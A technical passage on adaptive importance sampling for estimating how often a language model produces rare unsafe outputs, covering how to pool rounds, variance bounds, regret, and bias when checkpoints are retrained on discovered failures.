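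Freezing the proposal wastes every earlier sample, as *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) notes. How much this matters depends on how fast the proposal improved. Owen and Zhou compare using only the last of several equal-sized rounds with using the best combination of all of them. If each round has a tenth of the variance of the one before, using only the last raises the variance of the estimate by at most 11%. If each has half, the variance at most doubles. If the rounds don't improve at all, the variance is multiplied by the number of rounds. When learning starts from a model that almost never produces the event, the early samples are nearly worthless for the estimate, so freezing wastes little beyond the computation spent on learning.

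### Keeping a running sum

Averaging all the samples, each with its original weight, gives an unbiased estimate by the martingale argument. The estimate is also consistent if the variance under the successive proposals stays bounded. This method needs no extra computation because the evaluator never has to recompute an old weight.

Its weakness is that a bad early round stays in the average. Suppose μ = 10⁻⁶ and the evaluator draws ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the first from the target distribution and the other nine from proposals so good that each round gives almost exactly μ. In 99.9% of runs the first round contains no event, and the overall estimate is about 0.9μ, which is 10% too low. In the remaining 0.1% the first round usually contains one event with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 101μ. The average over all runs is μ, consistent with the theorem. Leaving out the first round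 would give almost exactly μ every time.

The evaluator can leave out early rounds without causing bias if the decision depends only on rounds excluded from the estimate. For example, the evaluator could wait for the first round in which at least 10% of outputs are unsafe, then count the next five rounds, whatever they contain. The round that reaches 10% must be excluded because the evaluator selected it for having many unsafe outputs. The evaluator can keep updating the proposal during the five counted rounds.

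### Averaging the proposals in the denominator

The average proposal in the example comes from a method called deterministic mixture weighting. If the evaluator draws N₁ samples from q₁, N₂ from q₂ and so on, with N in total, every sample gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / [(N₁q₁(x) + N₂q₂(x) + …)/N].

An output then has a very large weight only if all the proposals under-represent it. If one proposal rarely draws B but another often does, B has a moderate weight whichever of them drew it.

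With these weights, the pooled estimate is unbiased if the proposals are fixed in advance. The expected number of times that x appears in the pooled sample is N₁q₁(x) + N₂q₂(x) + …, which cancels the sum in the denominator of x's weight and leaves p(x). *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Cornuet, Marin and colleagues, 2009) applies the same weights to proposals learned along the way. After each round, the method recomputes the weights of all samples so far and fits the next proposal to them. An early sample's weight then depends on later proposals, which depend on that sample, so the cancellation fails. Cornuet and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is biased, and they could not show that it converges as the number of rounds grows, which is the setting they intend it for.

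They recommend it for its accuracy. In a test with a banana-shaped target distribution in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, they compared it with an adaptive sampler that kept the original weights. Each method used 200,000 samples. Mixture weights gave a lower mean squared error in all 18 comparisons, by 9% to 84%. The errors were averaged over only ten runs. Both methods divided by the sum of the weights, and they estimated means and variances, not probabilities of rare events.

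*Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Marin, Pudlo and Sedki, 2012) presents a modified method that fits each proposal only to the latest round, using that round's original weights, and applies the mixture weights once, at the end. With this change, the estimate provably converges to the truth as the number of rounds grows, if the weights satisfy certain variance conditions and the round sizes N_t grow fast enough for the sum of 1/N_t to be finite. In a genetics problem with two unknown parameters, the modified method came closer to the true distribution than the original method or pooling with the original weights. However, that test used rounds of 100, 200, 300 and so on. The sum of 1/N_t would be infinite if this pattern continued indefinitely, so the theorem does not cover it.

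The modified method is consistent but still biased at any finite sample size. With only two rounds it is identical to the original, so both give 0.152 in the example. The bias can be much larger if the event has many forms. Suppose the event consists of 1,000 equally likely outputs, and the initial proposal draws them all equally often. The updated proposal puts probability 0.9 on the output that was drawn and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With one draw from each proposal, the mixture-weighted estimate is 0.2% of μ in 90% of runs and 9% of μ on average. A language model that can nearly memorise its training samples could behave like this.

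Even here, the mixture weights have a smaller root mean square error than the original weights, 0.95μ against 1.5μ. This difference reflects the choice of criterion more than the quality of the method. Yang and colleagues point out that the squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, however far it falls below the truth, whereas an estimate of ten times the truth scores 81. Underestimates are usually the more serious error when evaluating unsafe outputs.

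One of two ways to use mixture weights without bias is to learn the proposals from a separate stream of samples, as Cornuet and colleagues suggest. Given that stream, the proposals are fixed, so the proof for fixed proposals applies to the remaining samples. In the two-output example, the evaluator would make one draw to learn the updated proposal, then a fresh draw from each of the two proposals. The estimate averages 0.2 with a typical error of 0.056. This is the same error as the biased version, but it takes three draws instead of two.

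The other way is to take the second draw from the mixture itself, which is the average proposal, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The average proposal is then the correct denominator for that draw's weight. With the original weight for the first draw, the estimate is also 0.2 on average, and the typical error is 0.044. This error makes the method look better than it is, because half of the mixture is the ideal initial proposal. Still, sampling from a mixture of old and new proposals requires hardly any extra draws and limits the damage from a bad update.

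Mixture weights also take computing time with language models, because the evaluator must keep every proposal and score every output under all of them. For the 38,400 training outputs and 300 proposals of Iterative Unalignment, this would mean about 11.5 million scorings.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The variant that divides by the sum of the weights, mentioned earlier, is called self-normalised importance sampling:

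μ̃ = Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

Dividing by the sum of the weights helps when the evaluator knows the proposal density q only up to a constant, as with proposals that weight whole prompts by the model's logit. That sum must represent the entire target distribution, so the proposal has to cover the harmless outputs too.

Self-normalised estimates are consistent but biased, and Owen and Zhou give the size of the bias as proportional to 1/n for n samples. In the two-output example, the harmless outputs have a total probability of 0.8 under the target, so the true probability of an unsafe output is 0.2. Suppose a fixed proposal draws A and B with probability 0.25 each and a harmless output half the time, keeping the harmless outputs in the same proportions as the target. An unsafe output then has a weight of 0.4 and a harmless one 1.6. With two samples, the self-normalised estimate is 1 if both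 are unsafe, 0.2 if one is, and 0 if neither is, so its average is 0.35. The average is 0.222 with ten samples and about 0.202 with a hundred.

For a rare event, the bias can be much larger than μ. If μ = 10⁻⁶ and the proposal again draws unsafe outputs half the time, in the right proportions, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all of ten samples are unsafe, in which case the estimate is 1. That alone makes the average estimate nearly a thousand times μ. With 20 samples, the average is still about twice μ, and the bias becomes small only with more samples than that.

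Delyon and Portier prefer self-normalised estimates because the ordinary ones were far less accurate in their experiments. They were estimating the mean of a normal distribution, where an error in the total weight affects the numerator and denominator alike and largely cancels. For an event of probability 10⁻⁶, the numerator and denominator depend on almost entirely different samples, so little of the error cancels.

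Korba and Portier (2021), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling meets Mirror Descent*, reduce the variance by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which introduces some bias. These flattened weights are unsuitable for estimating the probability of a rare event. Under the zero-variance proposal every weight is μ, so with a power of one half the estimate for μ = 10⁻⁶ would be 10⁻³. Korba and Portier use the flattened weights to construct the next proposal, letting the power rise towards 1. This does no harm to an evaluation, because the martingale argument holds however the evaluator arrives at a proposal.

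### Giving better rounds more weight

Instead of dropping early rounds, the evaluator can compute a separate estimate μ̂_k for each round k and combine them:

μ̂ = Σ ω_k μ̂_k, with Σ ω_k = 1.

If the evaluator fixes the weights ω_k in advance, the combined estimate is unbiased. Its variance is smallest when each ω_k is inversely proportional to the variance of the estimate from round k. These variances are unknown, and the obvious solution is to estimate them from the samples.

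Owen and Zhou warn against weighting each round's estimate by the inverse of its estimated variance. In rare-event problems, a round that happens to miss the outputs with large importance weights has both a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so it gets a large share of the combination and pulls the result down. A round with no events has an estimate and an estimated variance of zero, so the formula gives it infinite weight.

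Suppose the evaluator in the two-output example draws two rounds of ten samples from a proposal with probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. There is a 58% chance that at least one round contains no B. All ten contributions in such a round equal 0.111, so its estimated variance is zero and it receives all the weight. Averaged over all outcomes, the combined estimate is about 0.165 instead of 0.2. Adding more rounds of ten increases the bias, because at least one round without B becomes almost certain and the estimate approaches 0.111. The method is consistent only if the number of samples per round grows.

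Delyon and Portier describe the same problem and avoid it by basing each round's weight on how far its importance weights p/q are from their true mean of 1. This suits an evaluator who wants a proposal close to the target, but not one who wants to find rare events. A first round drawn from the target has importance weights of exactly 1, so it would receive infinite weight even though it almost certainly contains no event.

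Owen and Zhou recommend giving round k a fixed weight ω_k proportional to √k. If the variance of round k falls as k⁻ʸ for any y between 0 and 1, the pooled estimate's variance is at most 9/8 of the smallest possible, for any number of rounds. The evaluator doesn't need to know y. With equal-sized rounds, multiplying each round's estimated variance by ω_k² and summing over rounds also gives an unbiased estimate of the pooled estimate's variance.

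The square root rule assumes steady, moderate progress. If three rounds with a variance of 1 precede ten with a variance of 0.01, the rule gives over six times the minimum variance. In rare-event problems, the variance can fall far more abruptly as the proposal improves. In the earlier example of an exponential variable exceeding 20, the relative variance fell from 490 million to 27 over five successive proposals. With equal rounds, applying the rule to all five would give a variance about 700,000 times the minimum. If the rule is applied to only the last three, the variance is within about 2% of the minimum. Owen and Zhou advise giving the first few rounds zero weight if they are likely to be poor. The evaluator has to decide how many rounds to exclude before seeing their results.

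### What to log for each sample

Whether an estimate is unbiased depends on how the evaluator produced it, and nobody can reconstruct that from the outputs alone. For each sample, including harmless, failed and truncated ones, the log should contain:

- **The order of events.** The sample's number and round, and a record showing that the proposal was final before the draw.
- **The exact proposal.** The saved parameters or steering settings, the temperature, any cut-off for unlikely tokens, and the random seed. Mixture weights require every earlier proposal as well.
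- **The prompt and the output as token numbers.** The same text can correspond to several token sequences with different probabilities.
- **The log probability of each token under p and under q.** Logarithms are necessary because 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.4 have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The values must describe the distribution that the software really sampled from, after temperature and cut-offs. A consistent error of 0.1% per token changes the weight of a 1,000-token output by a factor of 2.7.
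- **The probability of the prompt under p and under q**, if the proposal also changes the prompts.
- **The verdict**, with the judge's version and score.
- **The sample's role.** Whether it serves for learning, for the estimate or for both, the weight of its round, and the rule that settled this before the draw.

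## Whether online learning reaches the best variance

The pooling rules keep an adaptive estimate right on average, but they do not limit its variance, which depends on how quickly the proposals improve. Delyon and Portier prove that, under certain conditions, as the number of samples grows, the estimate becomes as accurate as if the evaluator had used the best proposal from the start. However, their definition of "best" is narrow, and the number of samples needed can be more than any evaluator will draw.

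### The central limit theorem and the oracle property

Let V_j be the variance of one contribution under the proposal that draws sample j. The central limit theorem of Delyon and Portier requires that the variances V_j converge to some value V*, and that the average of the contribution raised to some power slightly above 2 stay below a fixed limit for all the proposals. The error of the running average after n samples, multiplied by √n, then approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V*. The typical error is about √(V*/n), the same as for n independent samples from one proposal with variance V*.

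The errors of different samples are uncorrelated, so the variance of the estimate is the average of the V_j divided by n. If the V_j converge to V*, so does their average, and the effect of a few bad early proposals shrinks as n grows. A round can be any size, even a single sample. The theorem does not cover mixture weights, which break the martingale property.

Two further theorems give conditions under which the variances converge. At each update, the evaluator chooses the parameter that minimises an objective, such as cross-entropy or variance, estimated from all the samples so far. Under these conditions, the chosen parameter converges to the one that minimises the true objective, so the limiting variance is the same as for an "oracle" who knew that parameter in advance.

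The exponential example, with the event X ≥ 20, meets the conditions if the evaluator restricts the proposal mean to between 1 and 50. This range is compact (closed and bounded). Cross-entropy varies continuously with the mean and has a unique minimum at 21. The required moments are finite for every allowed mean, whereas a mean of 0.5 or less would give infinite variance. The limiting relative variance is therefore 27.

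### Where language models strain the conditions

For a language model too, limiting the size of the parameters makes the parameter set compact, but the optimum is not unique. A low-rank adapter is a product of two matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the model unchanged. These duplicate optima are harmless because the central limit theorem requires only that the variance converge. Separate optima with different variances are a more serious problem, since training could end at any of them.

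The oracle result also assumes that each update finds the exact minimum over all past samples. Fine-tuning takes a limited number of gradient steps, often using only the latest batch, and may stop far from the minimum. If the evaluator then freezes the proposal, the variance stops changing, but V* is only the variance of the proposal that training produced.

If the parameters are bounded and the decoder excludes no tokens, every possible output of limited length has a finite weight, so the moment condition holds for these outputs. But the limit on the weights can be enormous, such as 5⁵⁰ (about 10³⁵) in the earlier example of token-by-token mixing. The theorem holds for any finite limit, but when the limit is this large, it doesn't show how many samples the normal approximation needs.

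### Three meanings of optimal

An evaluator could hope to reach zero variance, the lowest variance of any proposal in the chosen family, or the variance of the proposal that minimizes the learning objective. The earlier five-token example, where the event consists of aaaaa and the less likely bbbbb, shows how much these can differ.

| Proposal | Relative variance | Samples for 10% relative error |
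|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest variance in the family (a with probability 0.675) | 7.5 | 750 |
| Lowest cross-entropy in the family (a with probability 0.9) | 1,000 | 100,000 |

An evaluator who learns a proposal by minimizing cross-entropy converges to the one in the last row of the table. The oracle property still holds, because the oracle uses the same proposal. Minimizing variance instead would lead to the proposal in the second row, but reaching the first row would require a different family of proposals.

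If the family contains the zero-variance proposal and learning converges to it, the error shrinks faster than 1/√n. Owen and Zhou note that the variance can fall exponentially from round to round in such problems, but they consider these problems unrepresentative. If either condition fails, the variance of each sample stays above a positive minimum.

A family that becomes more flexible as samples accumulate can avoid this floor, but the gain shrinks as the dimension grows. Owen and Zhou cite a two-stage method that builds its proposal by smoothing the first sample. With N samples in total, the method's mean squared error falls as N to the power −(d + 8)/(d + 4) in d dimensions. The rate is N⁻¹·⁸ in one dimension but about N⁻¹·⁰⁴ in 100, hardly better than the ordinary N⁻¹.

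### The cost of learning as regret

Regret measures how much accuracy the evaluator loses while learning, which limits do not show. It is the extra variance compared with using the best available proposal throughout. In *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation*, Neufeld, György and colleagues (2014) study an evaluator who chooses one of K unbiased estimators with unknown variances for each draw and averages all the results. The estimators could be proposals with different steering settings.

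If V_k is the variance of estimator k, V* the smallest of these variances and T_k the expected number of draws from estimator k, the mean squared error after n draws is exactly

V*/n + R/n², with R = Σ T_k(V_k − V*).

Each draw from a worse estimator adds that estimator's excess variance to the regret R. Suppose two proposals have relative variances of 10 and 1,000, and the evaluator makes 10,000 draws. Using the worse proposal for 100 of them gives R = 99,000 and almost doubles the squared error, which raises the relative error from 3.2% to 4.5%.

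Neufeld and colleagues show that this is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Since all the estimators have the same mean, the one with the smallest average squared contribution has the smallest variance, so the negative of the squared contribution can serve as the payout. If the contributions are bounded, standard bandit algorithms keep R growing only as fast as ln n, so the extra error, R/n², becomes negligible compared with V*/n as n grows. No algorithm that reliably finds the best estimator can make R grow more slowly in general.

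But for rare events, the constants in these bounds can be very large. Suppose the evaluator is choosing between the two five-token proposals in the table. The cross-entropy proposal draws bbbbb on average once in 100,000 samples, so 1,000 samples have a 99% chance of not including it. Without bbbbb, the cross-entropy proposal's average squared contribution is about 1.4μ², compared with 8.5μ² for the minimum-variance proposal. The cross-entropy proposal therefore looks six times better, although its true average is about 1,000μ².

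UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is designed to avoid such mistakes by giving each option a bonus that shrinks as that option is tried more often. The bonus must be scaled to the largest possible squared contribution, which is 10⁸μ² here because bbbbb has a weight of 100,000μ × 0.1. At that scale, the bound on the number of draws from the worse proposal exceeds the whole budget unless the budget is more than about two trillion draws.

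Neufeld and colleagues also tested the approach on financial options, choosing among 16 importance samplers. Across 1,000 simulations, the best bandit algorithm beat an older adaptive method in the long run. For one type of option, the older method did better than most of the bandit algorithms early on, possibly because it could use mixtures of samplers. If samplers take different amounts of time per draw, the quantity to minimise is the variance times the average time per draw.

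### Regret with a fixed list of prompts

*Online Variance Reduction for Stochastic Optimization* (Borsos, Krause and Levy, 2018) addresses how to learn how often to sample each item on a list. The intended use was training machine learning models, but the items could also be prompts. For estimating the average rate of unsafe responses over n prompts, the best fixed proposal draws each prompt in proportion to the square root of its elicitation probability.

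Their algorithm keeps a running total for each prompt. Every unsafe response adds 1 divided by the prompt's current sampling probability. The algorithm adds a constant to each total and samples prompts in proportion to the square root of the result. It also mixes in a share (n/T)^(1/3) of uniform sampling, where n is the number of prompts and T is the number of draws. With 300 prompts and a million draws, the uniform share is about 7%. Korba and Portier also mix in a fixed safe distribution, whose share shrinks to zero slowly enough that it keeps supplying samples.

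For T of at least n, the expected total of extra squared contributions, compared with the best fixed proposal, is at most

74 L n^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where L is the largest possible squared loss, which is 1 for a yes-or-no verdict. If the evaluator could observe a response to every prompt in each round, the bound would be 27L√T + 44L. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average cost of learning per draw goes to zero.

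With 300 prompts and a million draws, the first bound allows an extra 4.95 in average squared contribution per draw. The average for uniform sampling is only μ, which is 0.0001 if one response in 10,000 is unsafe. At that rate, uniform sampling reaches a 10% relative error after a million draws, but the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement over uniform sampling until about 10²⁰ draws.

The algorithm also adapts slowly with the constants used in the proof. In this example, a prompt would need about 15 unsafe responses before its sampling weight rose by 40%. Borsos and colleagues tuned the constants in their experiments, which they ran on tasks without rare events. Their method trained an image classifier to a given score ten times faster than uniform sampling, but gave no advantage in a clustering task where the best distribution was nearly uniform.

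Regret can also be measured by divergence instead of variance. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) describes an earlier adaptive importance sampler, DAISEE, whose total excess Kullback–Leibler divergence grows roughly as √T. The paper's own algorithm explores little and keeps this total constant up to logarithmic factors. The improvement in divergence is large, but variance may not improve as much.

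### Splitting a budget between learning and estimating

Suppose the evaluator can draw B samples, uses m to learn a proposal, and estimates μ from the rest. More learning improves the proposal but leaves fewer samples for the estimate. As a simple model, let the relative variance after learning be v(1 + c/m), where v is the lowest value the family can reach and c is the number of learning samples that brings the variance down to twice that value. The squared relative error is then

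v(1 + c/m)/(B − m),

which is smallest at m = √(c² + cB) − c. For large budgets this is close to √(cB), so the best learning budget grows with the square root of the total. The table uses c = 1,000.

| Total budget B | Samples for learning | Share of budget | Variance relative to an oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,300 | 23% | 1.86 |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 9% | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,000 | 3% | 1.07 |

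The oracle uses all B samples with the best proposal. The last column approaches 1 as the budget grows, in line with the oracle property, but an evaluator with 10,000 samples still has almost twice the oracle's variance. If the excess variance falls only as 1/√m, the best learning budget m grows as B^(2/3), which is still a shrinking share of B.

Akyildiz and Míguez reach a similar conclusion for gradient learning of exponential families. With exact gradients, the number of steps needed to bring the learning error down to the level of the family's floor does not depend on the accuracy the evaluator wants, so higher accuracy requires more samples for the estimate but no more learning steps.

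The value of c is unknown in practice, but the evaluator can compare the computation needed for further training with the number of samples it would save. With a relative variance of 32, reaching a 10% error takes 3,200 samples. Training that halved the variance would save 1,600 of them, so it would be worthwhile only if it took less computation than drawing those samples. For a 1% error, the same training would save 160,000 samples.

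Using too few learning samples can also cause errors that a larger final sample does not fix. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues consider proposals made by smoothing a fixed number of learning samples. For every final sample size, they construct a target distribution for which the estimate is unbiased but its average error stays above a positive constant that does not depend on the sample size. The target changes with the sample size, so this worst-case result does not predict the error for any one model. Under their conditions, mixing a fixed distribution with heavier tails into the proposal restores the usual 1/√n rate. The remaining penalty for imperfect learning then shrinks as the learning sample grows, provided that the fixed distribution's share of the mixture falls at a suitable rate.

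### Discounting early rounds

An evaluator who estimates from every sample does not have to split the budget, but poor early rounds stay in the average. Suppose again that μ is 10⁻⁶ and the first 1,000 samples come from the target distribution, and that all later proposals have a relative variance of 10. After n samples in total, the squared relative error is approximately

(1,000 × 10⁶ + 10n)/n².

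The first term, which comes from the first round, is larger than the second until n reaches 100 million. By this formula, the evaluator needs about 317,000 samples to reach a 10% error. Leaving the first round out of the estimate reduces that to 2,000 samples, including the 1,000 discarded. The central limit theorem still gives both estimates the same limiting variance.

Delyon and Portier's weighted adaptive importance sampling gives poor rounds less weight. It sums (p/q − 1)² over the samples in a round and weights the round by the inverse of that sum. They tested it by estimating the mean of a normal distribution in up to 16 dimensions, with 100,000 draws per run and an initial proposal centred five units from the true mean in every coordinate. Averaged over 100 runs, the weighted method was clearly more accurate than the unweighted one.

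Fifty rounds of 2,000 draws also did better than five rounds of 20,000, which suggests that frequent updates help. With enough draws, the weighted method beat sampling from the target itself, the experiment's "oracle". This is possible because the target is not the minimum-variance proposal for estimating a mean.

These weights favour the wrong rounds when events are rare. A formula suited to rare events would compare each contribution with its true mean, μ, which is the unknown quantity being estimated.

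Weights fixed in advance do not require μ. The square root rule of Owen and Zhou also works well when the variance stops falling after some rounds. In their example, the variance falls as 1/k for six rounds and then stays constant for four more, and the rule gives less than 4% more variance than the best possible weights. If the variance might fall as fast as 1/k², weighting round k in proportion to k gives at most about a third more variance than the best possible weights in the long run. Neither rule gives a nearly useless first round a small enough weight, so the evaluator should still leave such rounds out.

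### Before the first event

None of these results helps the evaluator find the first event. Until it occurs, the estimated learning objectives are zero for every parameter. The limit theorems still hold because infinitely many samples will eventually include events. In the exponential example, an evaluator who started from the target without rising thresholds would need about 485 million samples on average to see the first event.

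A bandit algorithm can be misleading at this stage. A proposal that has never produced the event has an average squared contribution of zero, so it looks perfectly accurate. A proposal that has produced some events has a higher average, so the algorithm ranks it as worse. Only the exploration bonus counteracts this ranking.

With a yes-or-no judge, every verdict before the first unsafe output is "no", just as it would be for a model that can never produce one. An adaptive method could avoid repeating outputs, but this hardly narrows the search among 10⁴⁷ possibilities. The evaluator needs information beyond these verdicts, such as a graded harm score, a refusal direction or a differentiable surrogate.

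Learning can still fail after the first unsafe output is found, because a flexible language model can memorise that output and stop exploring other unsafe outputs. Smaller updates or a penalty for moving away from the tested model can prevent this, but the limit theorems do not give the number of different unsafe outputs the evaluator should collect before relaxing these constraints.

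## When the model or the prompt source changes during the evaluation

The results on learning assume a fixed target distribution, but the target may change during a long evaluation. The developer may replace the model with a newer checkpoint, the attacker model that writes the prompts may improve, or users may turn to other subjects. The weighted average is still unbiased, but the quantity it estimates may not be the one the evaluator wants to report.

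### The average over the period

Let p_t be the target distribution at draw t. Its event probability is

μ_t = Σ p_t(x) h(x).

The evaluator draws x_t from the proposal q_t and records the contribution c_t = p_t(x_t)h(x_t)/q_t(x_t). Suppose that the history determines both p_t and q_t before the draw, and that q_t covers every unsafe output that p_t can produce. Then

E(c_t | history) = Σ q_t(x) · p_t(x)h(x)/q_t(x) = μ_t.

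The fixed-target argument still applies with μ_t in place of μ. The errors c_t − μ_t still have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the average of n contributions is an unbiased estimate of the average of μ₁, …, μ_n. The judge may change too, as long as the evaluator fixes each new version before making the draws that version will score.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* to programs that repeatedly see a situation, choose an action and receive a reward. They use data from a policy that keeps learning to estimate the average reward a fixed target policy would have earned so far, even if the situations and rewards drift over time. Their target policy stays the same, but each contribution is also right on average when the target changes.

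Suppose half of the samples come from a checkpoint with an event probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and half from its successor, whose probability is 1 × 10⁻⁴. The pooled estimate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ on average. This is the correct average for the period, but two and a half times the current model's risk. Taking more samples from both checkpoints in equal numbers would not reduce this gap.

The average also weights each checkpoint by its number of samples, rather than by how long it was deployed or how many users it served. If 9,000 of 10,000 samples came from the older checkpoint, the pooled estimate would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ on average. To estimate the risk that users faced, the evaluator can compute a separate estimate for each checkpoint and weight it by the checkpoint's share of traffic. If the older checkpoint served 20% of the traffic, the average risk was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

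The weight must use the p_t that applied when the sample was drawn. An evaluator who computes p from a saved copy of the model estimates the risk of that copy, even if the developer has since deployed another version.

If the evaluation influences the model, the average of the μ_t depends on chance. Two evaluators who start with the same model may find different failures, and if the developer fixes what each of them found, they end up testing different models. Each estimate is right on average for that evaluator's own series of models, but neither gives the risk of a model that nobody had tested. Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that past actions do not affect later situations and rewards, because otherwise the meaning of the quantity they estimate would depend on the actions taken. Without this assumption, their intervals would still cover the quantity, but only as one defined conditional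 on that particular past.

### Reusing samples for a scheduled checkpoint

In the simplest case, a developer releases checkpoints on a schedule and does not use the evaluation in training them. The evaluator can then reuse old samples by giving each output x, drawn from the q used for the old checkpoint, the new weight p_new(x)/q(x). The evaluator needs to run the new model over the stored text to get its token probabilities, but does not need new outputs or verdicts. The estimate is unbiased because the new checkpoint does not depend on the samples, provided that q gives nonzero probability to every unsafe output the new checkpoint can produce.

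The drawback is that the variance rises if the proportions of the unsafe outputs change. In an earlier example, the event consisted of output A, with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵, and output B, with probability 10⁻⁵, and the proposal drew them with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05. The table shows how well the same samples work for two possible successors.

| Checkpoint | Probability of A | Probability of B | Relative variance | Samples for 10% relative error |
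|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 100 |
| Both outputs half as likely | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 100 |
| Only A suppressed | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 15.5 | 1,550 |

Halving the probabilities of both A and B leaves the ideal proposal unchanged, since it depends only on the proportions within the event. The old samples are better for comparing the two checkpoints than for measuring either one, because every contribution is exactly halved and the estimated ratio is therefore 0.5 in any run that contains an event. Suppressing only A instead makes the model nearly ten times safer, but 91% of the remaining risk is then in B, which the old proposal rarely draws.

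A new checkpoint usually changes the probability of almost every token a little, and over a long output these changes spread out the importance weights, as small errors in a proposal do. Old samples are therefore most useful for short outputs and small updates. After a larger update, or for answers of a thousand tokens, drawing new samples will often take less compute than making up for the high variance of the old ones.

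### Retraining on the failures that the evaluation found

Reweighting old samples fails if the developer trained the new checkpoint on them. Suppose a model has 100 unsafe outputs, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, so their total probability is μ = 10⁻⁴. The evaluator uses a proposal that draws only these outputs, all equally often. Every sample has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is exact.

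Twenty draws find about 18 of the 100 unsafe outputs, since 100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 18.2. The developer retrains the model until it never produces those, and the other 82 keep their old probability. The true risk is now about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the new model gives all 20 old samples a probability of zero, so reweighting them gives an estimate of zero in every run.

Fresh draws from the same proposal would give the correct estimate on average, because 82% of them would hit a remaining unsafe output with a weight of 10⁻⁴. Drawing more samples before the change would not help. With 200 draws, the developer would find and remove about 87 of the unsafe outputs, leaving a risk of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the reweighted estimate would still be zero.

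The martingale argument fails because the developer used the results of the draws to determine p_new. Real retraining also generalises, so it may suppress some failures that the evaluation did not find, or create others. The stored samples contain no information about either effect.

Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) call this problem reuse bias in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They study reinforcement learning programs that improve a policy on stored experience and then estimate its reward from the same experience. If the program picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, that estimate is, on average, either correct or too high. Even one small gradient step makes the average estimate too high, unless the gradient is the same for every possible set of stored data. They also construct cases in which the estimated reward is arbitrarily large and the true reward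 arbitrarily small. In safety training, a high reward corresponds to a low rate of unsafe outputs, so the bias makes the model look safer than it is.

Ying and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not remove the bias, because their upper limit on the error does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. An upper limit alone cannot prove this, but in the example with 100 outputs, the estimate can stay at zero for any number of stored samples while some risk remains. To reduce the bias, they add a penalty during training that keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. The penalty reduced the bias in their experiments, but it is a tool for the developer, and an evaluator who needs an unbiased estimate must still draw new samples.

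Old failures can be a misleading guide to how a model fails now. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated agents to drive a car or keep a humanoid body standing, then restarted the finished agents from situations in which they had failed during training. One of the five humanoid agents handled all of these situations but still fell in others. For the driving agents, fewer than 20 of the old situations could occur in the test, and none led to a crash, yet the median driving agent still crashed about once in a thousand new episodes.

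An evaluator can avoid the problem by holding back part of the sample. If the developer in the example receives only ten of the 20 draws, retraining removes 9.6 outputs on average, and the true risk is about 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. Reweighting the other ten draws gives the same figure on average, with a relative error of about 10%. The held-back draws must not influence the developer's share, including through the choice of proposal. If the developer retrains in response to the result, the next checkpoint depends on the held-back draws too, so they can't be reused to evaluate it.

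A large gap between estimates from old and new samples can also reveal that a developer trained on the evaluation. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, built a test of this kind for image classifiers. They altered the test images to make them harder, used importance weights to get a second unbiased estimate of the error rate, and compared it with the original one. The test detected overfitting to the training images but not to the test set of ImageNet, a popular benchmark. For a language model, the evaluator would compare the reweighted old estimate with one from fresh draws. If the fresh estimate were higher by more than chance could explain, that would suggest the old outputs were in the training data.

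### Attackers and simulated users that change

An attacker model can supply the target distribution or the proposal, depending on the question. If the evaluator wants to know how often this attacker succeeds, its prompts are part of the target distribution. The estimate of its average success rate remains valid even if the attacker learns from every reply, because its state is fixed before it writes the next prompt. But that average can be far from its current success rate. If the rate doubles after each round, rising from 1 × 10⁻⁵ in the first of five equal rounds to 16 × 10⁻⁵ in the last, the pooled estimate is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the final rate.

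An evaluator who wants to estimate the risk from ordinary traffic can use the attacker's prompts only as samples from a proposal distribution. Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for harmful prompts can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the ratio of a prompt's probability in ordinary traffic to its probability under the search method. The attacker must then choose at random among many prompts, because one that always submits its best prompt so far has no chance of submitting any other harmful prompt. Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude a family of bandit algorithms, including UCB methods, for the same reason: past data fully determine their next action.

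The probability of a conversation with a simulated user is the product of the probabilities of the user's turns and the model's replies, each given the conversation so far. If the evaluator replaces the tested model with an unsafe version but keeps the same simulated user, the user's turns have the same probabilities under p and q. These probabilities cancel in the importance weight, so the weight depends only on the probabilities of the model's replies. The evaluator can therefore compute the weight without seeing the simulator's probabilities, as long as p and q use the same version of the simulator.

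### Prompts whose probability is unknown

For prompts from real users, nobody can compute p. One response is to estimate it, for example by fitting a language model to past traffic. If p̂ is the estimated distribution, the average of the estimate is

Σ q(x) · p̂(x)h(x)/q(x) = Σ p̂(x)h(x),

which is the event probability under p̂. If p̂ gives dangerous prompts a tenth of their real probability, the estimate is ten times too low however many samples the evaluator draws.

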